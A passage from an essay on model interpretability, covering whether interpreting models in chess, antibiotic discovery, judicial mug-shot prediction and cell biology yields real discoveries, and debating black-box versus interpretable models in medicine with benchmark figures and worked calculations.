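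The test's correct answers were also AlphaZero's moves, so the test wasn't independent of the model. Those moves are probably very good, but a grandmaster could score better just by learning to predict them. A different chess program could check whether the grandmasters' new answers were stronger moves than their old ones.

Strong players can check some of the individual ideas without AlphaZero. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. But the general concept that supposedly connects this puzzle with others is hard to put into words, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not capture it. The grandmaster who studied this concept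 solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

### A class of antibiotics

In 2024, Wong and colleagues used neural networks to look for antibiotics among untested compounds. According to the review *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, they trained the networks on the measured antibiotic activity and human-cell toxicity of 39,312 compounds. They then made predictions for 12,076,365 more.

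To find what the promising compounds had in common, Wong and colleagues searched each one for a "rationale", a fragment that the network would rate as active by itself. Molecules with the same rationale might belong to one structural class, which chemists could study and modify as a group.

The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* came disproportionately from the classes that the rationales had suggested. One class also reduced infections with a drug-resistant strain in mice. These experiments didn't depend on the network being right, and another laboratory could repeat them with the same compounds.

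The networks' predictions might have led to a new antibiotic even without explanations. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* recounts that Stokes and colleagues trained a network on only 2,335 compounds and used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that has an unfamiliar structure and kills bacteria in a new way. The rationales could also identify a class of compounds that share the active fragment. If one turns out to be toxic, chemists can try another.

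That is an advantage, but its size is uncertain. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, say that about 90% of candidate drugs fail before or during the first phase of human trials. If ten candidates each had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance would be lower for ten members of one class if the fragment that kills bacteria also harms people.

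### What judges see in a face

The earlier models predicted facts about knots, chess positions and bacteria. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied a model that predicted people's decisions, specifically whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail a defendant before trial. Using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot, it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. If everything on record explained 10% of the total variation, for example, the mug shot would explain up to 5%.

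A heat map could show that the model relied on the cheeks, but not what it was about the cheeks that mattered. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead used a second network, *G*, that turns a list of numbers *z* into a realistic face. If *m* is the predicted chance of jail, they could change the face a little at a time in the direction that raised or lowered the prediction fastest:

$$z' = z \pm \eta\,\nabla_z\, m\bigl(G(z)\bigr)$$

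Here η sets the size of each step. Changing pixels directly could alter the prediction just by adding meaningless specks, but *G* keeps the result looking like a face.

People then compared faces with high and low predicted risk and described how they differed. According to Bocconi University's account of the research, more than 30% of them named something like "well groomed". The procedure produced a second description, "heavy-faced". Both features correlated with judges' real decisions, even after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for demographics and the facial traits psychologists already knew about.

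Anyone can now test these hypotheses without the model by asking people to rate mug shots for grooming and comparing the ratings with judges' decisions. For a fair test, the photographs should come from defendants whose data was not used to develop the model, ideally from another county. To rule out confounders such as better lawyers, researchers could also give judges invented case files that differ only in an edited photograph.

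Ludwig and Mullainathan also checked whether the discovery was new, and they report that neither ordinary people nor experts already knew about these features, even tacitly. This is evidence that the procedure did more than get people to state the obvious, but it doesn't show that the face-editing was necessary. People might have noticed grooming by comparing real mug shots of jailed defendants with those of released ones.

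### Models of cells and genes

Biology seems a promising place for such discoveries, because researchers have trained large models on more data than any person could read. Recent attempts to interpret these models have mostly found knowledge that biologists already had. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which used sparse autoencoders to extract more than 107,000 features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Many features matched known biological pathways, protein interactions or groups of genes that work together.

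Kendiukhov found little sign that the models had learned which genes control which others. Even when he used data from several tissues, only five of 48 transcription factors (proteins that regulate other genes) passed his test. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), he switched features off one at a time, recorded how later features responded, and compared the results with experiments in which biologists had turned down real genes. The models' internal connections gave the right direction of change in 56.4% of cases. Guessing would be right about half the time if rises and falls were equally common. He concludes that the models had learned which genes tend to be active together.

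This mostly negative finding is about two models. The gene experiments provide an outside check on it, but no other research group seems to have confirmed it yet. The finding suggests that a biologist who inferred regulatory relationships from these models would get many of them wrong.

Other projects are still building the tools. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, describes its interpretation module as an initial step and not a fully validated tool for discovery. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model to label features in a protein structure model and turns each label into a falsifiable prediction. A lightweight screening step reduced the evaluations needed per interpretable feature by a factor of about 4.4, but it found only slightly more than half of the interpretable features. A successful prediction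 may show that a label fits, but not that the label describes anything new to biologists.

### Does the confirmation do all the work?

One objection is that interpreting a model gives us no reason to believe a discovery. A mathematician who doubts the knot theorem should read the proof, which doesn't involve the network. The theorem would be just as certain if someone had thought of the natural slope without a network.

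This is correct for proofs but not quite right for experiments, because how much we should believe a positive result depends partly on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly supports 5% of false ones. If 1% of the hypotheses tested are true, only 14% of those that pass are true. If 20% are true, that figure rises to 80%. A method that picks better hypotheses therefore makes a positive result from the same experiment more convincing, as well as saving time and money.

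Choosing what to test is therefore a contribution in its own right. Ludwig and Mullainathan defend their procedure similarly, saying that generating hypotheses is valuable in itself. This argument is especially strong when tests are expensive, since nobody can test twelve million compounds on bacteria in the lab.

But published successes can't show that a method picks better hypotheses than the alternatives. Davies, Veličković and colleagues present two successes, which isn't enough to calculate a success rate. The chess study is more informative because it reports how many candidates the researchers discarded and how many of the 13 concepts the grandmasters failed to learn. The number of failed leads matters a lot when judging a correlation, though it doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. If a team tests 40 useless facial features at the usual 5% level, it should expect two to look significant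 by chance.

Much of the credit may also belong to the model's predictions rather than the interpretation. Wong and colleagues' networks had already reduced twelve million compounds to a short list before anybody looked for rationales. The success of the rationales within that list is the closest these cases come to measuring what interpretation added, but the measurement is imperfect because nobody randomly assigned chemists to work with or without the rationales.

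A fairer experiment would give two teams of chemists the same predictions and enough money to test the same number of compounds. Only one team would see the rationales. Researchers would then count how many distinct new classes each team found, and how many of these still worked in another laboratory. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates of the two teams' leads, each team would need roughly this many leads for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

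$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Each team would need about 200 leads to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 10% one. Testing that many is feasible for compounds in a dish but not for theorems about knots. A more realistic experiment in mathematics would give several groups the same table of invariants, give only some of them the network and its attributions, and see which groups found a relationship that was already proved but unknown to them.

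The other cases need simpler comparisons. Some grandmasters could study random positions from AlphaZero's games while others study the selected concepts for the same amount of time. Some volunteers could compare real mug shots while others compare the edited faces, and researchers could check which group's descriptions better predict the decisions of judges in another county. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that researchers mostly evaluate scientific models as predictors for particular tasks, not as sources of new concepts, which may be one reason such comparisons are rare.

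## Is a well-tested black box good enough?

Chemists can confirm that a compound kills bacteria without understanding the network that suggested it. Some philosophers think hospitals should treat a model's diagnoses the same way. They say doctors should use a black box if tests show that it is more accurate than the alternatives, and that insisting on a model people can understand may put patients at risk.

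### Treatments that nobody understands

London's comparison between models and drugs comes from the best-known version of this argument, published in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) repeats two of its examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods.

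Plausible theories, meanwhile, have led doctors to harm people. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by bone marrow transplants. A trial of beta-carotene for people at high risk of lung cancer ended early because those who took it were getting more lung cancer and dying more often than those who didn't.

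Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes. Doctors rarely know that much about a disease, so a good trial usually tells them more about a treatment than a theory does. London applies the same reasoning to models. If one model finds 92% of 10,000 patients with a disease and another finds 90%, a hospital that chooses the second will miss 200 more patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is firm assurance of a benefit that offsets the errors.

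The medical history supports only part of this conclusion. The surgeons relied on a theory instead of a trial, whereas most people who want interpretable models also want them tested. The examples show that an explanation is a poor substitute for a trial, but not that it adds nothing to one. Still, London's qualification is reasonable, because someone who prefers the second model should be able to say what patients gain in return for 200 missed diagnoses.

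Even a readable model normally shows only associations, so it does not give doctors an understanding of the disease. Doctors who can read the model may also be tempted to use it for decisions it was never tested on, as could have happened with the pneumonia model and asthma. London proposes that regulators approve each model only for specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Researchers would compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards.

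### What a good record justifies

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position in 2021 with a theory of knowledge called reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, people can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing how their eyes work. Similarly, a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a black box that has proved reliable. But Durán and Jongsma don't think being justified in believing the output tells the doctor what to do. A reliable prediction that a patient will survive an operation doesn't settle whether the patient should have it.

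One difficulty for this view is that a success rate depends on which cases it is measured on. A model that is right 92% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time for nine patients in ten and only 65% of the time for the rest. The overall rate doesn't justify trusting the model about a patient in the smaller group, and the doctor may not know that the group exists. A reliabilist can reply that developers should test more groups separately, but somebody has to think of a group before it can be tested, as with the labels on X-rays.

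Grote's objection that drug trials carry over to other hospitals better than trials of models do also applies over time. A pill will still contain the same compound in ten years, but a model's inputs change whenever a hospital buys a new scanner, and the manufacturer may replace the model. The contrast isn't absolute, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and ordinary patients often have illnesses that the people in the trial didn't have. Still, this difference makes continued checks an essential part of London's proposal.

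### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could do a lot of good in medicine, but they argue that London too quickly infers better health for patients from a model's accuracy, because a correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's advice even when they would do better by following it. This aversion is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque.

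Suppose doctors are right 85% of the time on their own, and a black box is right 92% of the time. If they distrust the black box and follow it for only half of their patients, they will be right 88.5% of the time overall. A readable model that is right 90% of the time would do better than that if doctors followed it for more than 70% of their patients. Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers would then have reason to build the readable model even if the doctors' preference for it were a prejudice.

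Doctors may also want something other than the most accurate answer. In interviews by Cai and colleagues, some practitioners wanted a program that would only point out suspicious areas on a slide, because a pathologist would examine those areas anyway. One said such a program didn't have to be very accurate.

Most of the experiments described earlier can't establish whether doctors would use a readable model more often, because they gave every participant the model's advice and tested post-hoc explanations. A hospital might also keep the more accurate black box and overcome doctors' distrust by showing them its results on past patients. And patients may agree with London. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability before accuracy in health care than in other settings.

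However, Hatherley and colleagues also said in 2023 that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems improved patients' health. If so, many black boxes hadn't passed the kind of trial London requires. A high score on stored images is only a first step towards passing such a trial.

### Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

Two articles from 2021 argue against trying to avoid the choice in medicine by adding post-hoc explanations to a black box. Boris Babic and colleagues warned in the journal Science that such explanations may give doctors a false sense that they understand the model. They thought regulators should care more about how well a model works when doctors use it. In The Lancet Digital Health, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a related point about heat maps. If a map highlights part of a lung, the doctor still has to guess what in that area affected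 the model's output, and will tend to assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead.

Rudin gives an example of how little a heat map can reveal. The maps for one picture of a dog looked essentially the same whether they were supposed to explain the answer "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Rudin also describes how an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the secret risk score COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS used only those two.

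*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a recent article in the Hastings Center Report, takes a more favourable view. It accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, but says they can help doctors understand how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and the system, and help doctors justify their decisions.

The first claim is plausible. A doctor who knows that a model's risk estimates mostly rise with age and blood pressure can anticipate many of them, even if the exact calculation is more complicated. The second has weak support, since the pooled benefit of adding an explanation to advice was small and fell almost to zero in the most careful studies. The third is true in a limited sense. If a heat map draws a doctor's attention to a shadow on the lung, the doctor can explain to the patient why the shadow is worrying. That may justify the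 decision to operate, although nobody has shown that the shadow led to the model's prediction.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but doesn't conclude that testing is enough. Rudin thinks people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and that these models will usually be as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so.

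Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, say that people face a trade-off only if they can't have both of two good things and each option is better in some respect but not clearly better overall. London is willing to assume that doctors must sometimes choose between accuracy and interpretability, but thinks they should normally choose accuracy. Rudin denies that they usually have to choose.

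Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair tickets, inspection reports and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the results, noticing errors in the data or in their own assumptions, and preparing the data again. A black box could have used the improved data too, but Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors the team found were simple models with meaningful inputs.

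The other main example is COMPAS. Rudin says that a model with three rules is equally accurate at predicting whether somebody will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
- anyone with more than three.

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a person's file is

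$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

With only age, sex and the number of offences to enter, the chance is about 3%. The simple rules also make it obvious that the seriousness of the current crime plays no part. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. Companies have little reason to offer the simpler model, because nobody would pay per use for three rules that fit on a card.

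These are good examples, but they may favour simple models. Whether someone will be arrested depends on many things that courts don't record, so a complex model may find little more in the data than a simple one. Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income, where there is "often" no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models. For images, Rudin says more cautiously that people can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

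According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin and Joanna Radin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate. This policy wouldn't force hospitals to accept more errors, so London's objection hardly applies. It would require developers to build a good interpretable model and publish the comparison, which Rudin thinks few of them currently try to do.

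### Tables of data

Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

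A larger comparison is less encouraging. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 methods on 51 datasets that they had selected by hand from more than a thousand. They rate the methods with the Elo system from chess, in which a method with rating *A* should beat one with rating *B* in this share of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(B-A)/400}}$$

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, had a rating of 1,292, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM and 1,569 for a neural network called RealMLP. At these ratings, the EBM would be expected to lose to LightGBM about 80% of the time and to RealMLP about 83% of the time. The EBM's rating comes from a weighted combination of several tuned versions, which is harder to interpret than a single version.

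These results can be compatible with Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion, because an Elo rating reflects how often a method wins but not by how much. A model that loses by a tenth of a percentage point on four out of five datasets would have a poor rating but still be good enough for most purposes.

Differences in accuracy matter more for the simplest models. *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, includes a leaderboard from October 2026 with 44 datasets where the task is to predict a number. Switching from a linear model to the best method on each dataset would lower the error by 24% on average, compared with 8% for LightGBM and less than 4% for the leading model. So if a linear model's typical error on house prices is $40,000, the best method's might be about $30,000. The leaderboard doesn't include the EBM, which would probably do much better than a linear model.

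Most of the leaders are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of other tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the way they process data opaque, though it finds some interpretable structure inside one of them. The best of these models would beat LightGBM about 87% of the time, based on the leaderboard's ratings. Comparisons with the black boxes of a few years ago may therefore understate what people now give up by choosing a readable model.

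Readable models are improving too. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to make a neural network for tabular data interpretable. In its developers' own tests, it matched every black-box baseline on two datasets and did slightly worse than XGBoost, a tree-based method, on a third. The choice of readable model also matters. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and short formulas found by a search program were consistently the best interpretable methods for predicting numbers, but that no method was consistently best for sorting cases into two classes.

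Rudin objects that all benchmarks of this type use fixed datasets, so nobody reads a model, notices that a heart rate of zero really means "normal", and corrects the data. The objection is fair, but testing it would require a different experiment, in which one team works with readable models, another works with black boxes, and both may improve the data as they go. Erickson and colleagues also use only data for which a random split is appropriate, so an advantage on their benchmark might shrink at a new hospital.

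### Images and text

For images, researchers often use a concept bottleneck model. It first estimates concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing and the shape of its beak, and then identifies the species from those estimates alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that this restriction often lowers accuracy. Some developers add units that bypass the concepts, which recovers some of the lost accuracy but leaves part of the prediction without a basis that people can read.

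The remaining accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes can be small. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a gap of 3.45% or 2.44%, depending on the black box used for comparison. But it finds that concept bottleneck models can also be highly accurate when the "concepts" are 512 random words. Accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest.

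Some concept bottleneck models may have lost so little accuracy because they are less interpretable than they look. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that training makes a unit good at predicting its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. A unit labelled "red wing" might also encode the background. *MonoQPM* (2026) adds that people frequently need post-hoc analysis to understand inherently interpretable image models thoroughly, although such models were supposed to make that analysis unnecessary.

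The results for text vary with the design. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, report that their models classify text about as well as black boxes, and sometimes better. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a fixed set of concepts may leave out information the task needs. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) describes a small model that classifies documents by comparing them with learned examples. It classified 69.8% of film reviews correctly, while ordinary models got 84.9%. An ordinary classifier given the same compressed reviews got 85.1%, so the model lost accuracy when comparing reviews with examples, the step meant to make it interpretable.

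Writing text is harder than classifying it and needs far more concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers hope to reach millions. Perhaps a person could check the few concepts that contributed most to one sentence. But Rudin prefers small models because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and nobody could read all of Steerling as they might read three rules about arrests. The tests on classification also don't show that a readable design could match the best general-purpose language models.

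### How many errors must readers catch?

Suppose a hospital does have to choose between a black box that is right 92% of the time and a readable model that is right 90% of the time. The readable model could make up the difference if doctors notice and correct some of its errors. Let *c* be the share of its errors that they correct. If they never spoil a right answer, the readable model draws level when

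$$0.90+0.10\,c=0.92$$

so *c* must be 0.2. Doctors would have to catch one error in five.

That is too generous, because people who look for errors sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. If doctors spoil a share *s* of the right answers, the condition becomes

$$0.90\,(1-s)+0.10\,c=0.92,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c=0.2+9s$$

The number 9 appears because the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so there are nine times as many chances to spoil an answer as to correct one.

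| Right answers spoiled | Errors that doctors must correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 8.9% | 100% |

Beyond about 8.9%, the readable model can't match the black box even if doctors correct every error. The figures count all errors equally, so a lower *c* could be enough if doctors mainly catch the dangerous ones.

The two-point gap is also uncertain. If the developers tested each model on a separate sample of 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points. At the low end, the readable model would already be ahead by half a point, while at the high end doctors would have to correct 45% of its errors, without introducing new ones, to match the black box.

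The calculation so far has assumed that nobody overrules the black box. Doctors who can overrule a readable model can usually overrule a black box too, and they may do it badly. If they reject 5% of its right answers and correct 20% of its errors, its accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. The readable model would then be better if doctors left its answers alone.

The experiment with radiologists and GPT-4 gives a rough idea of realistic rates of overruling. If doctors overruled the readable model as often as those radiologists overruled step-by-step reasoning, and every rejected error became a right answer, they would be right 89% to 92% of the time, just short of the black box on its own. If they overruled the black box as often as the radiologists overruled a bare diagnosis, its accuracy would drop to 80% to 89%.

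These figures come from only 20 cases, and GPT-4's written reasoning differs from a readable model. But they suggest that the hospital's answer may depend less on the two points of accuracy than on whether doctors will be overruling the model. London's argument is hard to reject if the black box will make the decision alone. If doctors will have the final say, the hospital needs a trial that compares doctors using one model with doctors using the other.
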